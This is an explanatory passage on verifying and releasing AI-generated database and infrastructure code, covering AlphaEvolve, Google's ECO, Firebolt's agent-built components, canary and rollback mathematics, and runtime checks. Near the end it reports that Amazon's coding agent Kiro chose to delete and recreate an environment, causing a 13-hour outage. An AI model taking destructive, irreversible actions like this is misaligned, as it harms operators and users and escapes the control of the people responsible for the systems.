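Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve Spanner, its distributed database, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Spanner collects new data in sorted files and merges them later, a step called compaction. Each merge writes some of the same data to disk again. Write amplification is the amount of data written to disk divided by the amount users asked to save. AlphaEvolve refined the rules for compaction and cut write amplification by 20 percent. For example, if saving one gigabyte had caused ten gigabytes of writes, it would now cause eight.

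According to the same announcement, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better policies for choosing which data to remove from a cache, work that had previously taken people months. It also led to compiler techniques that made software take up nearly 9 percent less storage, a figure that refers to the size of programs, not the data in a database. Google doesn't describe how it tested the Spanner change or how widely the change is in use.

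*ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about a different Google system, which makes small speed improvements across the company's C++ code. The system collects examples of slow code that engineers have fixed. It then uses measurements from running programs to find functions that use a lot of computing time, and vector search to find the ones that resemble the old examples. A language model edits the code, automated tests check it, and the model reviews its own work. A person then reviews the change, and Google monitors its effect after release.

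In one example, the old code checked whether a name was in a table of counts, added it if it was missing, and otherwise increased its count. The model replaced this with a single operation that adds one to the count. This works only because that kind of table treats a missing count as zero, so the same edit would be wrong for some other tables.

Google has released more than 6,400 of these changes, which save the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores. The abstract says that ECO catches incorrect changes before release, but also that 99.5 percent of the changes caused no rollback, so about 32 may have caused one. The changes average about four lines, so this rate is weak evidence of how reliable a generated database with thousands of lines would be. A faulty change can also go unnoticed and never be rolled back.

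### Firebolt's generated transaction manager

Firebolt, a company that sells an analytical database, says it is rebuilding its product with coding agents. Mazzotta, Saidi and colleagues report in *Modular Monoliths* that agents took less than a week to rewrite in Rust a component that keeps track of tables, users and transactions. These are a vendor's statements, and the paper doesn't say that customers are already using the new component.

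The agents' code had to pass thousands of Firebolt's existing SQL tests. A second check ran tests through both the new component and a DuckDB extension that uses the same record format, then compared the stored records row by row. A third checked that the records followed rules they must always obey, including in parts that Firebolt had added to the format. Mazzotta and colleagues conclude that once these checks are right, "the synthesized code is right by construction".

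That conclusion is too strong. PostgreSQL's whole regression suite failed to catch many of the bugs in pgrust. Firebolt's checks are broader, but they also cover only the cases and rules that someone included. The design does limit the risk of data loss, because the component stores its records in PostgreSQL instead of handling durability itself.

Firebolt also has a program that starts, resizes and upgrades groups of database servers. Its developers described the program's design in TLA+, and a model checker found 1,386 reachable states. They run 892 of these as tests of the real code, to catch any differences that develop between the code and the design. In *Synthesizing Database Kernels*, Firebolt's chief executive, Wagner (2026), calls generating the central parts of a database "scary" and says it needs strong guarantees.

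### From review to rollback

A staged release begins with review and limits how many people a new fault can affect. A reviewer can read a four-line change closely, but has to rely more on tests, proofs or deterministic simulation for a large engine.

The next step is shadow running. The old code keeps handling users' requests while the new code receives copies of them, and a program compares the results. This is differential testing on real requests, so it includes cases that the developers didn't think of. It works best for queries that only read data. Code that changes data needs its own copy of the database, because otherwise it might, for example, record every purchase twice. The two versions may also process simultaneous requests in different orders, so not every difference is a bug.

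In a canary release, the new code answers a small share of real requests, perhaps 1 percent. Engineers monitor errors, crashes, memory use and response times, and raise the share in steps if they see no problems. Response times matter even for code with a correctness proof, such as GenDB-V's, because it can still become very slow. If something goes wrong, engineers roll back the release by sending all requests to the old version.

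Firebolt uses a different method, called a blue-green release. It starts a complete set of new servers beside the old ones, then moves the traffic over. Engineers can switch back quickly while the old servers are still running, but a fault can affect all users of the new servers at once.

Data files and settings need a staged release as well. The Week's *Blackouts* describes how a file at the web security company Cloudflare unexpectedly doubled in size in 2025, spread across the network and crashed the system.

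### A one-in-a-million fault

A canary release can easily miss a rare fault. If each request has a probability p of triggering it, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a fault that strikes once in a million requests, the results are as follows:

| Canary requests | Chance that the fault appears |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
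| 4.6 million | 99% |

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and a fault in its new code affects one request in a million. A canary release that sends 1 percent of requests to the new code has about a 10 percent chance of triggering the fault in one day, and needs about 30 days to reach a 95 percent chance. After a full release, the fault would occur about ten times a day. Sending 10 percent of requests to the new code would cut the 30 days to three, but expose ten times as many users each day.

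The formula assumes that the fault occurs at random and that someone notices every time. If monitoring catches only one occurrence in ten, a 95 percent chance of detection takes 30 million requests. Wrong answers are particularly easy to miss because they often come without a crash or an error message.

Some faults occur only under specific conditions, not at random. If the new code fails only on orders with more than 64 lines, and no canary customer has such an order, even a billion requests won't reveal the fault. Google had rolled out the code behind its June 2025 outage region by region without trouble because nothing during the rollout made that code run.

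### Damage that remains after a rollback

Rolling back a release doesn't repair data it has already damaged. Silent data corruption is the most serious case. Suppose a new compression routine rewrites 10 million old records a day and damages one in a million. After a week, about 70 records are damaged. If the release is then rolled back, the old code reads those records and returns the wrong values without an error. The damage may also have spread to other servers and recent backups.

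Restoring an older backup recovers the 70 records but loses every legitimate change since then, unless the database kept a log that it can replay. Checksums, short numbers calculated from the data, can reveal later damage. But if the new routine calculates the checksum after damaging a record, the checksum will match the damaged record. It is safer to calculate the checksum first and keep the original files until a trusted program has read the new ones and confirmed that they contain the same data.

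A rollback also can't recover a confirmed order that the new code never saved, reverse a payment, or undo showing one customer's records to another. Sometimes a rollback isn't possible because the old version can't read files in the new version's format. Developers can avoid this by releasing a version that reads both formats before one that writes the new format.

### Checking answers at run time

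A program can keep checking new code after release and switch to a trusted system when a check fails. This works well when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a load balancer can confirm that every expert in a language model has at least one copy before it uses a new assignment. If any expert has no copy, it keeps the previous assignment.

Many database answers are harder to check. Confirming a total, for example, usually takes as much work as calculating it again, which would cancel the speedup. The system can instead recalculate a random 1 percent of answers with an established database. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, these checks have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one error in 100,000 queries. By then, users would have received about 100 wrong answers, so sampling limits how long a fault lasts but doesn't protect each user.

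The trusted system also needs enough capacity. Suppose a generated engine needs a tenth of the computing time of the old database, and the company has cut its servers to match. If 20 percent of queries suddenly have to use the old database, the total work rises to

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8

times its usual level, and the remaining servers may be overloaded. A single change in the data could cause this if many queries rely on the same assumption. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback regularly under a realistic load.

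### Outages blamed on AI

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AI tools had been involved in at least two outages at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The second incident involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a forum page that quotes the article, adds that the tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

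Amazon replied that the December interruption came from misconfigured access controls, not AI, and could have happened with any developer tool. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon denied that the second incident had affected AWS. It also said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

The two accounts of the December incident can be reconciled, because an agent can choose a destructive action and overly broad permissions can let it carry that action out. In its reply, Amazon addressed the permissions but didn't dispute the reported decision to delete the environment. In both accounts, the problem was an action the agent took, not a fault in database code it had written.

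In March the *Financial Times* linked AI-written code to outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal page. The newspaper had already corrected some of its claims. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, considers Amazon's two replies defensive. Outsiders can't determine what caused each incident without Amazon's full internal reports. They also can't compare the failure rates of people and AI tools, because neither Amazon nor the newspaper says how many changes either group made without causing an outage.

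A series of outages in November 2026 led to similar suspicions. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the government and the affected companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked, and that Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage. The story does say AI can contribute indirectly, because AI tools are finding many security flaws and companies can introduce new faults as they rush to fix them before attackers can use them.
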